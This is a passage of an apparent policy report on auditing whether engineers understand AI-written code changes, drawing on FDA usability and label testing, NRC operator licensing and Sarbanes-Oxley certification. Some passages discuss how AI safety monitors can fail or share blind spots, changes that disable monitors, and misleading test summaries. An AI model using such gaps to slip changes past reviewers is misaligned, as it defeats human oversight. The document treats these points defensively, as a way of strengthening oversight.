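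Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether developers learn a new tool less well when AI helps them, which is a slightly different question. The participants, 52 according to Oertel and colleagues, completed two coding tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. According to PPC Land, half worked without AI as a control group, and everyone then took a 14-question quiz. Anthropic reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the control group, a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The largest difference was on debugging questions. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant.

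These results support including a seeded defect in the interview, because finding one is a debugging task. The results don't show how well an experienced engineer understands a particular change. According to *Vibe Coding*, participants who asked follow-up questions and requested explanations kept their comprehension, so how people use AI may matter as much as whether they use it.

Balepur and colleagues come closer to an audit because they asked students about their own code. The agent group scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower overall. Within that group, students who accepted the agent's edits file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, compared with 62% for those who let edits through automatically. But the first group had only seven students and the second only six, and the first group had also done better on the background quiz.

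They also checked the questions, which an AI model had helped to write, by asking two students who had never seen the code to pick the real snippets from the fakes. The students got 38% right, when guessing would give 50%, so the wording did not give the answers away. An examiner should do the same with a few engineers who don't know the change, and drop any question they can answer.

None of these experiments tested professional reviewers on other people's changes in a large codebase. Bodkin and colleagues offer indirect evidence from more than 2,000 open-source AI repositories. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes with no detected AI use, much as they had in early 2024. But by June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of the early 2024 rate on those changes, and to 36% on changes with detected AI use. A company that reported only the share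 of changes reviewed would have missed this decline. Reviewers may be paying less attention, or they may have less to say because the code is cleaner. Bodkin and colleagues treat such figures only as a reason to look closer. An examiner could use them to choose some extra changes to audit, as long as those results are kept separate from the random sample.

### Comprehension gates

Comprehension gates come before the merge, when a change that nobody can explain can still be stopped. Some people set their own gates, like the student in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) who describes rewriting AI-generated code and making sure they understood it before using it. Tavantzis and colleagues report that one practitioner wants authors to explain how a change normally works, how it can fail and why they chose that approach. These are nearly the same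 questions as in the audit.

Amazon introduced a more formal review requirement during a 90-day "code safety reset", which *Vibe Coding* calls the most prominent documented example. Changes to about 335 critical systems needed review by two people, written documentation and approval. This makes it more likely that somebody reads a change carefully, but the reviews are still a process indicator because the rules, as described, did not require either reviewer to demonstrate understanding.

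At five minutes per change, a gate for all 5,000 of the invented developer's weekly changes would take about 417 hours a week, or more than 5,000 hours a quarter, compared with 375 hours a quarter for the audit. A gate for just the 250 high-risk changes would take about 21 hours a week. It would make sense to use a gate for those and audit a sample of all changes.

The company could then use the audit to test whether the gate works. Tavantzis and colleagues collected practitioners' advice, not trial results, and they call for studies of whether such practices help. The company could randomly require the gate for half of its medium-risk changes and compare the two halves' audit scores a week later. If engineers explain both groups of changes equally well, they may only be learning to pass the gate's quiz.

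Tavantzis and colleagues advise against using the scores to judge staff, because it would discourage engineers from admitting what they don't know. Bodkin and colleagues rule out disciplining individuals, although a failed audit would pause releases that depend on the work. There would also be far too little data to judge anyone, since with 60 interviews a quarter, most engineers would be interviewed at most once or twice.

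Some developers question whether people need to understand the code at all. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build coding agents and surveyed another 80. They describe an emerging approach in which a team keeps the specifications, tests and infrastructure it needs to rebuild its software on demand. Memorising how a component works is a waste of time if an AI will rewrite it next month.

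For such a team, the examiner should ask less about the mechanism and more about what the component must do and how the tests would reveal a failure. Someone still has to know whether the tests are good, and Lyu and colleagues warn that teams can come to treat tests as the standard of correctness simply because they exist. An examiner could check for this by planting a defect that all the tests miss and asking the engineer which test should have caught it.

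## How the FDA tests whether users understand devices and drug labels

No AI developer appears to run comprehension audits, but makers of medical devices and medicines have for years tested whether people understand their products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for the results before it allows some of those products on the market. For devices, companies watch a small number of people use the product and look for the cause of every dangerous mistake. For medicines sold without a prescription, companies question hundreds of people about the label and compare the share of correct answers with a target.

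The participants are a sample of the kind of people who will use the product, so the results show whether the product and its instructions are clear enough, but not whether a particular nurse or patient will understand them.

### Watching people use a device

FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) describes the procedure for devices, which the agency calls human factors validation. The guidance is not binding, and companies may use another method that satisfies the law.

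The company first lists the critical tasks, those that could cause serious harm if the user does them wrong or skips them. For an infusion pump, which delivers fluid or medicine into a patient, one critical task is disconnecting the line from the patient before flushing it. Analysts find these tasks by breaking the use of the device into steps, reading complaints about similar devices, and running informal trials of early versions. The FDA ranks tasks by how severe the harm would be and largely ignores how likely the mistake is, because designers don't anticipate many mistakes and discover them only when people try the device.

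The company then recruits at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. If both nurses and patients will operate the pump, the company needs at least 30 people. Its own employees should not take part unless they are the only users, as some repair staff are.

The test uses the final design under realistic conditions, which may include dim light or several alarms at once. Participants get the same training as real users, then wait an hour, or sometimes a day or more, before the test because people forget what they learn. Testers must not ask participants to think aloud, since people don't normally do that when using the product.

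Observers record each error and each "close call", in which the user makes a mistake but corrects it in time. They ignore speed unless it matters medically, as it does with a defibrillator. Testers ask open questions about knowledge that is hard to test by simulation, such as whether a nurse knows never to use a device in an oxygen-rich room. Afterwards, they interview participants about every error. The interviews cannot replace the observations, because people sometimes make several errors without noticing any of them.

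The FDA sets no pass mark. The company traces each error to its cause. In one of the guidance's hypothetical examples, three participants start to flush the line while it is still connected to the patient. In interviews, they say the options on the screen confused them, and two people who made no mistake report the same problem. The company redesigns the screen and repeats the test, and nobody makes the error. If 15 people had taken part, the company could have inferred from a score of 12 out of 15 that it had a problem, but not that the screen had caused it.

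Some errors have nothing to do with understanding. In another example, several people skip the disinfectant wipe before they prick a finger for a blood glucose test. They have read the warning and know the risk of infection, but say "that's just not how I do it." Clearer instructions would probably not change this, and the FDA would accept the remaining risk because the meter's benefits outweigh it. When an error does have a remedy, the company needs new data to show that the remedy works, and a promise of more training or a better manual isn't enough. An AI developer whose reviewers miss seeded defects should also have to show with new data that its remedy works.

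### Where the figure of 15 comes from

The FDA bases its minimum on a 2003 study by Faulkner, in which 60 people with varying computer experience used one piece of software. Faulkner analysed 100 samples of each size to see what share of the software's known problems each sample would have found.

| People in the sample | Average share of problems found | Share found by the worst sample |
|---|---|---|
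| 5 | 86% | 55% |
| 10 | 95% | 82% |
| 15 | 97% | 90% |
| 20 | 98% | 95% |
| 30 | 99% | 97% |

Using 15 people instead of five mainly protects the company against an unlucky sample. Doubling the number to 30 adds only two percentage points on average. The FDA calls 15 a practical minimum and acknowledges that no formula gives the correct number, because the chance of encountering a problem depends on the person, the setting and the problem. Results from one piece of software also may not apply to an infusion pump, let alone to an AI agent.

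A test with 15 people can easily miss a rare error. If 5% of users would make a certain mistake, there is a 46% chance that none of the 15 will make it. Even if nobody does, the true rate could be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. The FDA describes the test as mainly qualitative and does not use it to estimate how often an error happens. An AI developer that tested 15 reviewers and published their average as a comprehension score would be using the FDA's sample size for a purpose it doesn't suit.

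### Questioning people about a drug label

People who buy medicine without a prescription may have nobody to explain it, so they depend on the label. A label comprehension study tests whether people understand the label and can apply it to a hypothetical situation. FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) recommends that companies set the "communication objectives", the messages that people need to understand, before the study starts. The primary objectives are the messages with the most serious medical consequences, and each has its own target comprehension level.

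The questions should make people use the information. One sample question gives a child's age and weight and asks how many teaspoons of medicine the child should take. If a question has only two answers, the interviewer should also ask for the reason, because half of those who guess will be right. The FDA also warns against offering "talk to a doctor" as a multiple-choice answer, since people who don't know may choose it because it sounds responsible. A quiz for AI reviewers would have the same flaw if it offered "ask the safety team" as an answer.

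The study succeeds only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above the target. The hypothetical developer's result of 51 adequate explanations out of 60 would meet a target of 70% but not one of 75%, because its interval starts at about 74%. Companies therefore have a good reason to test more people, which narrows the interval.

The sample must also include enough people with low literacy, and the company reports their results separately. Otherwise a good average could hide the fact that these people misunderstand the label. Researchers measure literacy with a short reading test, because years of schooling don't reliably predict it. An AI developer could similarly report separate results for reviewers who are new to a component.

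### The naloxone label

Naloxone reverses opioid overdoses. US deaths from these overdoses doubled from 21,089 in 2010 to 42,249 in 2016, and the FDA wanted naloxone sold without a prescription. Manufacturers said the cost and effort of consumer studies discouraged them from applying. The FDA therefore designed a model label itself, for the first time, and paid contractors to test it.

FDA's *Comprehension for OTC Naloxone (CONFER) Pivotal Label Comprehension Study* reports results for 710 people: 430 opioid users and their friends and relatives, 140 teenagers aged 15 to 17, and 140 other adults. A third of all participants had low literacy. After reading the label, each person imagined using naloxone on a friend and talked through the steps, then answered questions about other imaginary overdoses.

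The FDA set its highest target, 90%, for the instruction to call 911 immediately. The target was 85% for each of the other steps and for the first three steps together, and 80% for understanding what the drug is for and what an overdose looks like. The label met six of its eight targets. The table shows one target it met and the two it missed. Some of the figures come from the review *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*.

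| Message | Target for lower bound | Correct or acceptable answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the first dose | 85% | 98.2% | 96.9–99.0% |
| Call 911 immediately | 90% | 90.3% | 87.9–92.4% |
| Check the person, give a dose and call 911 | 85% | 81.1% | 78.0–83.9% |

For the 911 instruction, 641 people, or more than 90%, gave a correct or acceptable answer, but the label failed because the lower end of the confidence interval was below 90%. About 655 correct answers, or 92%, would have been enough. A label that exactly 90% of people understood would almost always fail this test, and one that 93% understood would pass about four times in five. A company that adopts the FDA's rule would therefore probably need a true score a few points above its target to pass.

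The FDA accepted the label anyway. Its reviewers argued that the 911 result was close to the target, that the scoring had been strict, and that a further analysis suggested true comprehension was higher, especially among the people most likely to use naloxone. They recommended that manufacturers look for clearer wording but allowed them to keep the original if nothing else worked better. The reviewers had not helped run the study, but they worked for the agency that had designed the label.

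The decision seems reasonable for a drug that can save lives, but it departed from the FDA's own 2010 advice to judge comprehension by criteria set in advance. Setting the target beforehand was still useful, because the FDA had to state that the label had missed it and explain why it was accepting the label anyway.

When Emergent BioSolutions applied in September 2022 to sell its naloxone nasal spray, Narcan, without a prescription, it could reuse the FDA's model label but still had to run a human factors study with its own packaging and instructions. The FDA asked its advisers whether untrained people could use the spray safely and effectively with only the information that came with it (FDA, 2023). Someone who knows that the next step is to give a dose may still fumble with the spray while a friend is unconscious. The FDA approved the first non-prescription naloxone spray on 29 March 2023,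 according to a press release cited by Drug Topics.

### Lovastatin and choosing the right drug

*The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* describes a label comprehension study of lovastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. More than 90% of participants correctly answered questions about what the drug treats, how often to take it and what dose to take. About 90% understood the warnings about age, pregnancy, breastfeeding and liver disease, and knew to stop taking it if they developed muscle pain.

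However, buyers also have to decide whether the drug is suitable for them, which the FDA calls self-selection. They must remember their medical history and check it against every condition on the label. The same review warns that people may do worse at this than their comprehension scores suggest, because they must combine several pieces of information. Suppose a buyer has to apply six conditions and gets each one right 90% of the time. If the mistakes were independent, the buyer would get all six right only 53% of the time. Real mistakes probably overlap, which would raise that figure, but we can't tell by how much from scores on single questions.

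A pilot study of a label for a non-prescription contraceptive pill, which *Regulatory Interventions* also describes, had a similar weakness. Among 163 people, at least 95% understood 10 of the 11 primary messages. But fewer understood two messages about who should take the drug: 89% understood that people who have had a blood clot should not take it, and 83% recognised that it was for people who can become pregnant.

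For this reason, the FDA prefers companies to test self-selection separately, or as part of an actual-use study, which examines how people use the drug. If a company includes self-selection in a label comprehension study, it should recruit extra people whose health problems rule out the drug. It should also leave questions about their medical history until the end, because asking earlier would prompt them to think about problems they might otherwise ignore. Label comprehension studies do not predict behaviour, and the FDA advises against using them to ask people what they intend to do.

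### Three tests for AI overseers

The same separation would improve tests of AI reviewers. Suppose the invented developer requires a specialist to approve any change that could affect safety monitoring.

| Test | Question about a drug | Question about AI review |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Can somebody with liver disease take it? | Which changes need a specialist? |
| Self-selection | Is it suitable for you? | Can you approve this change yourself? |
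| Actual use | Do buyers take it correctly at home? | Do reviewers pass these changes on during a normal week? |

A reviewer could recite the rule and still fail to recognise that a change to the logging code would stop the safety monitor from receiving data. The developer could test whether reviewers recognise such cases by giving them a mixture of changes, including some that only a specialist should approve, and counting how many of the specialist changes they approve themselves. Knowing when to hand over a change may be more useful than being able to explain most of it, but comprehension audits would mostly miss this skill because they ask engineers to explain changes they have already approved.

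The idea of critical tasks would also work well for AI developers. Since a developer can't test its reviewers on everything, it can list the mistakes that would do the most damage, such as approving a change that disables a monitor or lets test questions into the training data, and test for them in every round. This works even though the developer often can't say how likely a given mistake is.

The results would also be more useful if developers traced errors to their causes, because different causes need different remedies but can produce the same score. If nine of 60 engineers could not explain their changes, for example, the developer should find out whether they had too little time, trusted a misleading AI summary or used a review screen that hid part of the code.

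The small size of the groups is a bigger obstacle. The FDA would treat the engineers who prompt for changes, the people who review them and the managers who approve training runs as separate groups if their tasks or knowledge differed enough. A developer might have only four or five such managers. It could test all of them, but the results would reflect the individuals more than the design of the job, and a regulator might prefer to examine them one by one, as nuclear regulators do with reactor operators. All the participants would also be the developer's employees, and the FDA normally excludes a manufacturer's employees to avoid bias. The agency's exception for devices that only employees use would cover them, but an outside examiner would be a sensible precaution.

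The device procedure fits a provider's duty under Article 14 of the EU AI Act more closely, because both concern the product more than any one company's staff.

### When the product changes every few weeks

Naloxone hardly changes, and hospitals have used the injection since 1971. The interviews for its model label took more than ten weeks in 2018, after two earlier phases of testing. An AI developer that updated its coding agent every three weeks would release three updates during interviews of that length.

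A device test with 15 people is much quicker, but the developer would soon run out of participants. The naloxone study excluded adults who had taken part in any research study in the previous year. If the developer applied that rule and tested 15 new reviewers after each update, it would need about 255 reviewers a year. Letting people retake the test would solve this, but they might learn what kinds of planted errors to expect.

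The FDA lets companies retest only the parts of a device that a change affects, which reduces the testing burden. Its newest guidance, issued in May 2026 and in effect since August, also sets out three categories that determine how much evidence companies need to submit. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing, explains the categories with examples.

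| Category | Example | What the company submits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software that finds growths in the gut gets a better detection algorithm, but its interface stays the same | A conclusion and a short summary |
| 2 | An implanted infusion pump gets a larger reservoir, with no effect on critical tasks | A detailed explanation of why no new test results are necessary |
| 3 | The pump's programmer gets a colour touchscreen with new menus | A full report with new validation results |

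The Category 1 example is the closest to AI oversight, and the FDA's approach looks weakest there. Doctors who use the detection software may learn which growths it tends to miss and look harder for those. A new algorithm could miss different ones, even if it misses fewer overall, and the doctors would then be looking harder for the wrong growths. If the company changed the instructions or training to warn them, the update would no longer belong in Category 1, but the company would first have to notice the new pattern.

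Coding agents often change in this way. Engineers type into the same text box and read the same kind of summary, but the new model behind it makes different mistakes. A rule that required new tests only when the interface changed would miss most of the updates that matter to a reviewer. An FDA official described a related difficulty at the briefing, saying that the agency has not written a fixed definition of a complex interface partly because AI and adaptive algorithms keep changing what counts as one.

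The categories determine only what a company submits, and companies must still decide under their own procedures when to test. In *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, Lenz (2026) thinks the FDA may now look more closely at human factors records during inspections. She also advises companies to have their test results ready, because FDA reviewers will probably ask for them even when the guidance doesn't call for them. An AI regulator could use a similar system, requiring a short statement for a minor update and full results for a major one. Since developers would classify their own updates, the regulator should regularly ask for the records behind some of the short statements.

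A developer could also test lasting knowledge separately from knowledge that each update makes obsolete. Emergent could reuse the naloxone label because the steps for treating an overdose are the same whichever spray people buy. Likewise, reviewers need to know how to stop a training run and when to call a specialist whichever model writes the code, so an annual test of those skills may be enough. After each update, the developer could run the old and new models on the same tasks and compare their mistakes. If the new model made a new kind of mistake, the developer could plant examples in a few code changes and see whether reviewers caught them. This might take days instead of months, but it would cover only mistakes the developer had already found.

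## How nuclear reactor operators are examined and licensed

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) examines everyone who wants to operate a nuclear power reactor, and only licensed operators and supervised trainees may work the controls. This examination is a closer precedent than the FDA's user testing for checking whether particular people understand a particular system, because the FDA tests a sample of users to learn whether a product is clear enough.

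The federal licensing rules are in eCFR's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses*, and NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* explains how to write, run and grade the tests. A reactor operator works the controls, and a senior reactor operator also directs other operators. Both must pass a written examination and an operating test, which combines walk-through tasks with accidents on a simulator.

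### The written examination

The NRC bases the examination on an analysis of what operators do. Its catalogues, one for each type of reactor, list the knowledge and abilities the job requires and rate their importance on a five-point scale. Examination writers normally use only items rated 2.5 or higher. They pick these at random, with numbered tokens or a computer, and cover every system in a group before repeating any. This stops them from concentrating on topics that are easy to test or that the current class knows well.

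The two main types of American reactor have the same mix of questions.

| Topic | Questions for all applicants | Extra questions for senior operators |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies and abnormal events | 26 | 10 |
| Plant systems | 37 | 8 |
| General knowledge and abilities, such as radiation control | 6 | 7 |
| Reactor theory and thermodynamics | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 75 | 25 |

The pass mark is 80%, and the NRC does not round up, so an applicant needs at least 60 correct answers out of 75. Senior applicants need 80% overall and at least 70% on the 25 extra questions, so someone with 80 correct answers out of 100 still fails if only 17 of them are on the extra questions.

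The questions are multiple choice, normally with four options. An applicant who knows 55 answers and guesses the other 20 will, on average, get exactly 60 right. The result also depends on which questions are chosen. If the 75 questions were a simple random sample, an applicant who could answer 75% of all possible questions would have about a 19% chance of passing, and one who could answer 85% would have about a 9% chance of failing. Without further study, the weaker applicant would have a nearly 50% chance of passing within three attempts. Part 55 requires applicants to wait two months before a second application and six more before a third, and their employer must describe their extra training.

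Companies can write and grade the written examination themselves, but the NRC must approve it first, and NRC staff regrade every paper afterwards. The NRC's chief examiner then rechecks papers near the pass mark. The company also looks at how the whole class did on each question, because a question that most people miss may be badly written or reveal a gap in the training. An AI regulator could divide the work the same way, since a developer knows its own codebase far better than any inspector does.

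### Walk-through tasks and simulated accidents

In the walk-through, a new applicant performs 15 tasks and must complete at least 12 correctly. Most are done in the control room or simulator, and the rest are done elsewhere in the plant, where the applicant acts out any step that would disturb real equipment. Applicants may consult the manuals and diagrams they would have at work, but they must know some things by heart, such as the first actions in an emergency. Some tasks include a fault that forces the applicant to use another method.

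Examiners ask applicants to describe aloud what they are doing and seeing. Unlike the FDA in its device tests, the NRC wants to know what the applicant is thinking. Examiners can also ask follow-up questions, and they can fail an applicant on a correctly completed task if the answers show a severe lack of understanding.

The simulator test puts a crew through scenarios that usually last 60 to 90 minutes. In each scenario, several smaller faults typically lead up to a major accident. To prevent rehearsal, examination writers must create new scenarios or substantially change old ones. A reused scenario must include at least two events that did not appear in the plant's previous two examinations.

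Each scenario includes at least two critical tasks, which are actions that matter for the safety of the plant or the public. For each task, the crew must have a cue to act, a way to see the effect of their actions, and a realistic chance of success. The examiners also need a measurable standard that states when it is too late to act. The NRC explains that "start the pump if pressure falls below 1,400 psi" is inadequate because an operator who waited until the pressure reached zero would still have met it.

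The manual also lists "understanding" among its examples of standards that examiners cannot measure objectively during a scenario. An examiner cannot, for example, make it a critical task for an applicant to understand why the pressure is falling.

The NRC grades applicants' understanding by inferring it from their behaviour. The grading sheet covers whether an applicant's actions showed an understanding of how the system works. To mark an applicant down, the examiner needs evidence, such as a wrong answer to a follow-up question, a mistaken statement that the applicant acted on, or reliance on a colleague's knowledge. Applicants don't lose marks for pausing to think. Someone examining engineers who review AI could use the same rule and record what each engineer predicted, missed or asked a colleague to explain.

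### How one weakness can disappear in the score

Examiners score an operator from 0 to 3 on several parts of each competency. An ordinary error usually costs one point, a significant error two, and a failed critical task three. The competency called "operate plant component controls" has three parts with almost equal weights. Suppose an operator handles the controls perfectly and takes over from automatic systems when necessary, but scores 0 for understanding:

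competency grade = (0.34 × 3) + (0.33 × 0) + (0.33 × 3) = 2.01

The grade must be above 1.8, so the operator passes this competency. The written examination and walk-through would often identify such an operator, and an examiner can, with approval from NRC headquarters, recommend failing someone whose error had serious safety consequences. Operators who fail more than one critical task also fail the simulator test. But the way this grade is calculated is a good reason to report an AI reviewer's understanding as a separate score.

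If an operator makes a mistake and a colleague corrects it, the examiner grades the operator as if no one had corrected it. An AI developer should likewise count a seeded defect as missed if the reviewer approves the change and an automated monitor then catches the defect before it does harm.

### The lessons of Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Their instruments also showed a high water level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls pressure in the cooling system. The operators had learned never to let this tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. But the reactor was running short of water, and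 about half of its core melted.

The operators were doing what they had been taught. They had learned that a high level in the tank meant the reactor had enough water, but that was not true during this accident. The simulator they had trained on could not reproduce the combination of readings they were seeing. President Carter's commission on the accident concluded that their training had included too little on serious accidents.

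Afterwards, the industry rewrote its emergency procedures. Operators mostly had to identify the fault before they could use the old ones. The new ones are based on the plant's condition, so a crew can protect the core before it knows what has gone wrong. The NRC's manual lists procedures such as "response to inadequate core cooling". In a 1982 law, Congress told the NRC to set requirements for simulator training and for operating tests on simulators. Part 55 has had its present structure since 1987.

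Today's tests address the mistakes of 1979 quite directly. Examiners grade operators on whether they check that signals match the actual state of the plant. In the standard retraining programme, operators practise responding to losses of coolant every year. This practice covers how the plant behaves when the coolant reaches its boiling point.

The AI equivalent of the indicator light might be a summary stating that all tests passed. Tests can report success even when the code is wrong. A reviewer who has only seen accurate summaries has had no practice in doubting one. An examination could include a true but misleading summary and check whether the reviewer looks at anything else before approving the change.

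### One plant, one simulator

A licence is valid only for the plant or plants named in it, and it ends when the operator leaves the company. Much of what operators need to know is specific to their plant, such as the pressure at which a pump starts automatically or the order of steps in a procedure. The NRC can waive the tests for someone with extensive recent experience at a comparable plant, but that person must still have learned the new plant's procedures.

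The simulator has to match the plant for the same reason. It must respond to the operator and to accidents as the real plant would, and operators must be able to use the plant's own procedures on it. Applicants must carry out at least five significant control actions that change the reactor's power or the rate of its nuclear reaction before they qualify. NRC (2001) changed the rules to let them do this on a simulator, and Part 55 requires a simulator used this way to model the plant's most recent load of fuel.

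According to the eCFR, companies must test the simulator throughout its life, correct any differences they find, and, before each examination, let the NRC see any test failures they have not yet fixed. If a simulator cooled the core faster than the real plant does, the examination could be reliable but not valid, because operators who react too slowly for the real plant could consistently earn high scores.

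### Keeping a licence

A licence lasts six years, but operators have to keep requalifying. They take an operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination in each training cycle of up to 24 months. The standard programme also covers changes to the plant's design and procedures.

To keep a license active, an operator at a power reactor must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts per quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before working alone again.

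These rules partly address Anthropic's "paradox of supervision", the worry that relying on AI erodes the skills needed to supervise it. Reactors also run largely on automatic systems, and the NRC requires operators to practise and tests whether they can take over when a system fails. An AI developer could similarly require anyone who approves training code to review a minimum number of changes without AI help each quarter, and to occasionally trace a bug by hand.

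### Whether the results predict performance

Part 55 states that the tests determine whether an applicant "has learned to operate a facility competently and safely". The argument for this is that the questions and tasks are a fair sample of the job. Companies that use the NRC's "systems approach to training" must revise their courses based on how trained people perform at work. But Part 55 does not require anyone to check whether operators with higher scores later make fewer mistakes.

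Checking whether exam results predict how well operators perform on the job would be difficult. Applicants who fail don't run the plant, so researchers could only compare people who had passed. Serious accidents are too rare to serve as a measure of performance, and a whole crew responds to each one, which makes it hard to judge any one operator. Researchers could use later simulator results instead, but a person who does well on two simulator tests may simply be good at simulator tests. A pass is strong evidence that someone has demonstrated the required knowledge and skills, but weaker evidence of how they would behave in a real accident.

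AI developers could learn much more about their own tests, because reviewers make many decisions a week and a developer can plant defects in their ordinary work. A developer could examine 40 reviewers in January and compare their scores with the share of planted defects each had caught by June. People who failed could keep reviewing alongside a colleague who had passed, so that the comparison would include them too. If the scores were unrelated to the share of defects caught, the developer should change the examination before making it a condition of anyone's job.

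### Reactors that do not depend on operators

The NRC has begun to relax some of these requirements for plants whose safety does not depend on people. It finalised new rules, known as Part 53, in March 2026, more than a year before the legal deadline (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). The rules are optional for companies and took effect on 29 April (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*).

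Part 53 lets a company use its own safety analysis to justify how many licensed operators a plant needs. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that the approaches the NRC had considered for small plants under the older rules would have required exemptions. Part 53 also creates "generally licensed reactor operators", which reduces the need for site-specific licensing at certain plants, particularly those with "no reliance on humans to implement core safety functions", in the words of Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026).

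The framework is still changing. In October 2026, the NRC finalised an amendment that lets companies use data from government demonstration reactors in their applications (ExecutiveGov, *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*). A much larger proposal from July would amend Part 53 again, along with seven other parts of the regulations, but POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* does not list Part 55 among them. Companies can propose their own methods of examining operators, and NRC staff have interim guidance for judging these proposals.

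An AI developer could make a similar argument for testing its reviewers less. If automated monitors stop every dangerous change, it may not matter much whether the reviewers understand the code. This is sound in principle, but the developer would have to show that its safeguards work when people do nothing. It could plant dangerous changes in a sealed-off copy of its codebase, have the reviewers approve everything, and count how many get through.

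Current evidence suggests developers are far from this standard. Anthropic's automated reviewer would have missed about two-thirds of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Even a perfect score on planted changes would cover only the kinds of failure the testers had thought of. A reactor designer can sometimes rely on physics, for example to remove heat from the core without pumps, but an AI monitor has no such guarantee and may share blind spots with the AI system it watches.

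### What a licence for AI overseers would need

Part 55 applies to people who work a reactor's controls or direct those who do. It defines controls as the equipment that directly affects the reactor's power or the rate of its nuclear reaction, so most of the plant's employees don't need a licence. An AI regulator would need a similar boundary, which might cover anyone who can start or stop a large training run, or approve changes to training data, training objectives or safety monitors. At the invented developer, approving any of the 5% of AI-made changes in the high-risk group would require a licence.

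Some parts of such a licence could draw on existing work, but others would have to start almost from nothing.

| Part of the nuclear system | Equivalent for AI overseers | What is available |
|---|---|---|
| Task analysis and a rated catalogue | A list of what overseers must know and do, rated by the harm a mistake could cause | Incident records and the FDA's method of finding critical tasks, but no agreed catalogue |
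| Walk-through tasks | Stop a run safely, trace a change to its source, pass a case to a specialist | Easy for a developer to create |
| Simulator that matches the plant | A copy of the codebase, agents and monitors with realistic failures | The sealed-off copy that Chan and colleagues propose, but no standard for realism |
| Pass mark | A minimum score for each role | No evidence yet for any particular number |
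| Requalification | A fixed cycle, plus a test when the model changes | Comparing the mistakes of old and new models |
| Independent examiner | A regulator that approves the tests and checks the grading | No AI regulator with an examination system like the NRC's |

The simulator would be easier to build than a nuclear one in one respect, because a developer can copy software exactly. Realistic failures would be harder to simulate. Engineers can use physics to calculate what would happen if a pipe broke, even one that never has, but nobody has a comparable theory of how the next AI model will go wrong. The developer could replay past incidents and plant errors that the current model is known to make, but overseers might then learn to catch those failures and still miss new ones.

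Renewal would also have to be faster. If the invented developer updates its coding agent every three weeks and the full examination takes a working day, an overseer who repeated it after every update would spend about 17 days a year on examinations. An annual examination plus a one-hour test on the changes after each update would take about 25 hours, or roughly three days.

Existing AI rules and proposals don't require individuals to be licensed. The EU AI Act will require the overseers of high-risk systems to be competent, but not to pass an examination. Under Bodkin and colleagues' proposal, a failed audit would hold up the work without disqualifying anyone.

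The nuclear model also fits some overseers much better than others. Reactor operators follow written procedures to run a machine that other people designed. An engineer who watches a training run and can stop it has a similar job, and the developer could write procedures for it and test them on a simulator. An engineer who reviews a new training method is closer to the people who approve changes to a reactor's design. No catalogue can list in advance everything such a reviewer will need to know, because the change may be the first of its kind. A licence could show that this person knows the codebase and can find typical errors, but someone would still have to ask them about the new method to learn whether they understood it.

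## Executive certification under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

US securities law relies heavily on signatures, unlike the NRC, which examines every reactor operator in person. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other large companies. The Act requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify the reports that their companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. An AI regulator could, at little expense, ask a developer's research chief to certify that people understand the company's AI-made changes. However, executives certify less under the Act than one might expect, and do not claim to understand every transaction.

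### What the executives sign

Section 302 of the Act, now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, lists six statements that executives must certify in each quarterly and annual report. Several concern internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent or catch errors and fraud, such as a rule that two people must approve any large payment.

| No. | What each executive certifies |
|---|---|
| 1 | I have reviewed the report |
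| 2 | As far as I know, it contains no untrue or misleading statement about anything material |
| 3 | As far as I know, its financial information fairly presents the company's condition and results |
| 4 | We are responsible for internal controls, designed them so that material information reaches us, and evaluated them within the past 90 days |
| 5 | We have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud by managers or by staff with a significant role in them |
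| 6 | The report states whether the controls have changed significantly since we evaluated them |

Section 906 requires a second, shorter certificate, in which the executives state that the report fully complies with the reporting rules and fairly presents the company's condition and results. Under Title 18 of the U.S. Code, an executive who signs this knowing that the report falls short faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. If the false certification is wilful, the maximum rises to $5 million and 20 years. An executive who doesn't know that the report falls short commits no crime under this section.

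Section 302 has no criminal penalty of its own. The SEC's rule on the certificates, *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), explains that a false one could lead to SEC action and investor lawsuits. However, *SOX 302 Certifications* (2020), a legal article that reviews five years of enforcement, found the SEC disinclined to pursue a false certificate unless there was also fraud or a significant accounting irregularity. An executive who signs without reading the report therefore faces little risk if the accounts turn out to be sound.

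Under Section 304, if misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the chief executive and finance chief must repay any bonuses they received and any profits they made from selling the company's shares in the 12 months after the faulty report came out. The section doesn't specify whose misconduct counts or what the two executives must have known, so even an honest executive has a financial reason to check the accounts.

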